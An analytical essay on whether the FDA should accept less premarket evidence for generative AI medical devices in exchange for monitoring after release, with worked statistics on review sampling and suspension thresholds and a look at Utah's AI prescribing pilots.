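The FDA is asking whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks and rely more on monitoring. Innolitics, which helps companies get devices cleared, has argued for this since 2024. It points out that a premarket study covers one version of a device and one group of patients, months before launch, and that the cost can bankrupt a company before its first sale. Monitoring covers real use and continues as long as the product is on sale.

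Innolitics adds that any serious maker will monitor its product anyway. This weakens the case for accepting less proof before release in return for monitoring, because the FDA would mostly get that monitoring regardless. The agency gains only if makers commit to more monitoring than they would otherwise do, or share results they would otherwise keep private.

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that they came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies. The case for accepting less proof before release in return for monitoring depends on three claims: that tests before release can't cover the ways people will use a device, that monitoring will find harm soon enough, and that the FDA can and will act on it.

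### Covering the full range of use

Suppose the maker wants to test the chatbot on 50 complaints in four age groups and five languages, which makes 1,000 combinations. By the rule of three, 60 conversations without an error for one combination would put the upper limit on its error rate at 5%. Covering every combination would take 60,000 conversations, and the maker still wouldn't have separately tested pregnant patients or people with two complaints at once. The FDA similarly reasons that nobody tests a doctor on every situation that might come up.

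A good test is still possible when use is varied. If the chatbot made no serious errors in a random sample of 3,000 real conversations, the upper limit on its overall rate of serious errors would be 0.1%, however varied the conversations were. That sample is hard to obtain before release, when nobody knows what patients will ask.

Shadow deployment can supply the sample for software that drafts radiology reports, because the scans arrive whether or not anyone sees the draft, but not for a chatbot that has to ask patients follow-up questions. Actors playing patients can answer those questions, but only in cases that someone anticipated. A small release in which a clinician approves every answer would provide real conversations at much lower risk than an ordinary launch.

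A maker can also narrow what the device does. Innolitics describes UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol. A fixed protocol leaves far fewer possible decisions to test. Makers often choose how open-ended their products are, so the FDA could reasonably ask whether a narrower design would work before it accepts more uncertainty.

The Chamber dislikes the word "competency" because it suggests general, humanlike ability. It wants makers to test specific tasks, such as gathering information or recognizing when a patient needs urgent care. That seems right, and it implies that makers can test a good deal before release.

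### How soon monitoring finds harm

Repeating the benchmarks is the fastest kind of monitoring, and it suits supplier changes well. But a benchmark that is too narrow to establish safety before release is still too narrow when it is rerun every month. To find problems that nobody anticipated, someone has to look at real conversations.

Suppose 10,000 patients use the chatbot each week and it gives dangerous advice to one in 1,000, or ten a week. If clinicians review 100 random conversations a week, they will find their first dangerous answer after about ten weeks on average. By then about 100 patients will have received dangerous advice, and the maker won't be able to tell from one bad answer how common the problem is.

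A second AI system could choose which conversations to review, and the FDA asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring. If such a system flagged 80% of the dangerous answers and 2% of the others, clinicians would have about 208 conversations to read each week and would find eight of the ten dangerous answers in the first week. At three minutes per conversation, this would take about ten hours a week. If a system can perform this well, that is a strong argument for accepting less proof before release in return for monitoring.

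The second system may miss the chatbot's errors, especially if both use the same foundation model, so clinicians still need to review a random sample of the conversations it didn't flag. Clinicians can miss errors too, because a transcript doesn't show what happened to the patient afterward. For example, telling a patient that vague chest discomfort is probably heartburn may look sensible until someone sees the hospital record of a heart attack. Linking conversations to later diagnoses would help, but a company that sells directly to patients may have no access to their hospital records.

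There is no agreement on who should do this work. The FDA asks how to divide it among makers, clinicians, hospitals and others. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, because the groups think these companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. The American Medical Association has also called for risk-based oversight.

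The comments on the FDA's 2025 request about monitoring AI devices were similarly divided. Patients wanted stronger reporting after release, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do it, and device companies opposed new requirements, according to MedTech Dive. Industry groups argued that existing controls were enough (RAPS, *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*). If companies want less testing before release but no new duties afterwards, they are rejecting the added monitoring that was meant to make up for the reduced testing.

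### Whether the FDA can act

The discussion paper leaves open whether the FDA has the legal authority for these ideas. Lenz thinks that the premarket testing proposals fit existing processes, but that the proposals for control after release may need new legal authority. Current quality rules require makers to verify a device again when they change its design. A generative device's performance can drift without a design change, so those rules may need revision too.

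Before the paper came out, the device industry's trade group AdvaMed had argued that the FDA's existing powers were sufficient for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology had said the agency needed to update its pathways (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI*). The disagreement matters most for accepting less proof before release in return for monitoring, because a maker that already has authorization has less reason to accept new conditions.

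Even with the authority, the FDA may hesitate to accept less proof before release in return for monitoring. Lenz notes that earlier FDA guidance on premarket approval and De Novo requests already allowed manufacturers to settle some remaining questions about effectiveness with data collected after release, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this. She suggests that if it did so for generative AI, it might do the same for other devices.

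The FDA would also have to withdraw or restrict a product, perhaps on uncertain evidence, after patients and hospitals had come to rely on it. At a November 2024 meeting on generative AI, the consumer group Public Citizen (2024) asked the FDA to set thresholds for suspending such devices and procedures for promptly removing unsafe ones. Agreeing on a threshold before release seems essential, because a company can always find reasons to treat a month of poor results as an exception.

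For the chatbot, the rule might be to suspend it if reviewers find at least two dangerous answers in 400 randomly selected conversations, which is four weeks of review. If the true rate is one in 1,000, this rule would trigger a suspension in about 6% of four-week periods. If the rate rises to one in 100, it would do so in about 91% of them. To make a false alarm less disruptive, the maker could go back to having clinicians approve each answer while it investigates, rather than shutting the chatbot down.

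These arguments support the exchange for devices whose errors are mild, visible and easy to reverse, but not for advice about chest pain, where the first sign of a problem may be a death that nobody connects to the chatbot. The Chamber warns that badly designed rules could delay patients' access to useful tools. Such a delay would harm people who can't see a doctor, but a supervised release would give some of them access sooner without requiring the FDA to drop the premarket test.

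Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, has made a proposal for models built in academic medical centers. These centers can meet some of the conditions for the exchange better than most companies can, because their doctors can compare a model's advice with what later happened to the patient and their managers can switch the model off. But each center would be checking its own product, and good results there might not carry over to other hospitals. A center that builds on a commercial foundation model also faces the same supplier changes as everyone else.

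### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is testing a version of this exchange for low-risk treatment. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that an AI system from Nolla Health began prescribing acne treatments there in October 2026 without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews decisions after they are made. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

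In the FDA's terms, the system first acts under supervision and moves toward acting alone as evidence accumulates, while the possible harm stays limited. This seems better than an ordinary launch with monitoring because physicians can stop the first errors before they reach patients.

These samples are small, though. If the first 100 prescriptions contain no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3%. After 500 error-free prescriptions, it is about 0.6%, which would still allow 60 errors among the next 10,000 patients. A single error would raise the two limits to about 4.7% and 0.9%. The count also includes only errors that the physician notices. A physician who sees the AI's choice first may tend to agree with it, and some problems, such as a bad skin reaction, appear only weeks later.

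Utah had already allowed another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. Renewals are easier in one way, since a doctor has already chosen the drug. But if 500 renewals were spread evenly across so many medications, each drug would have only two or three, far too few to reveal a mistake specific to that drug.

An update also makes these counts misleading. Suppose the acne model changes after patient 400 and the next 100 prescriptions contain no errors. The total is 500, but only 100 of those prescriptions came from the current version, so the upper limit on its error rate is 3%, not 0.6%. If the company treated 100 patients a month and updated the model every month, the upper limit for each version would never fall below 3%. A supplier could also change the foundation model without telling anyone, and the company wouldn't know to restart the count.

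After a small change, the company can reuse the 500 stored cases instead of collecting new ones, if patients submit photographs and a fixed questionnaire. It runs the new version on the stored cases and asks physicians to review only the prescriptions that changed. If 12 changed and all 12 are acceptable, the new version has also made no errors in 500 cases. The upper limit on its error rate is again 0.6%, as long as new patients resemble the old ones and the developers didn't use the stored cases to build the update.

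This shortcut fails if the AI decides which questions to ask. A new version might ask about pregnancy where the old one didn't, and the stored records wouldn't contain an answer. For an update like that, the safest course is to return to the first stage and have a physician approve the next 100 patients' prescriptions.
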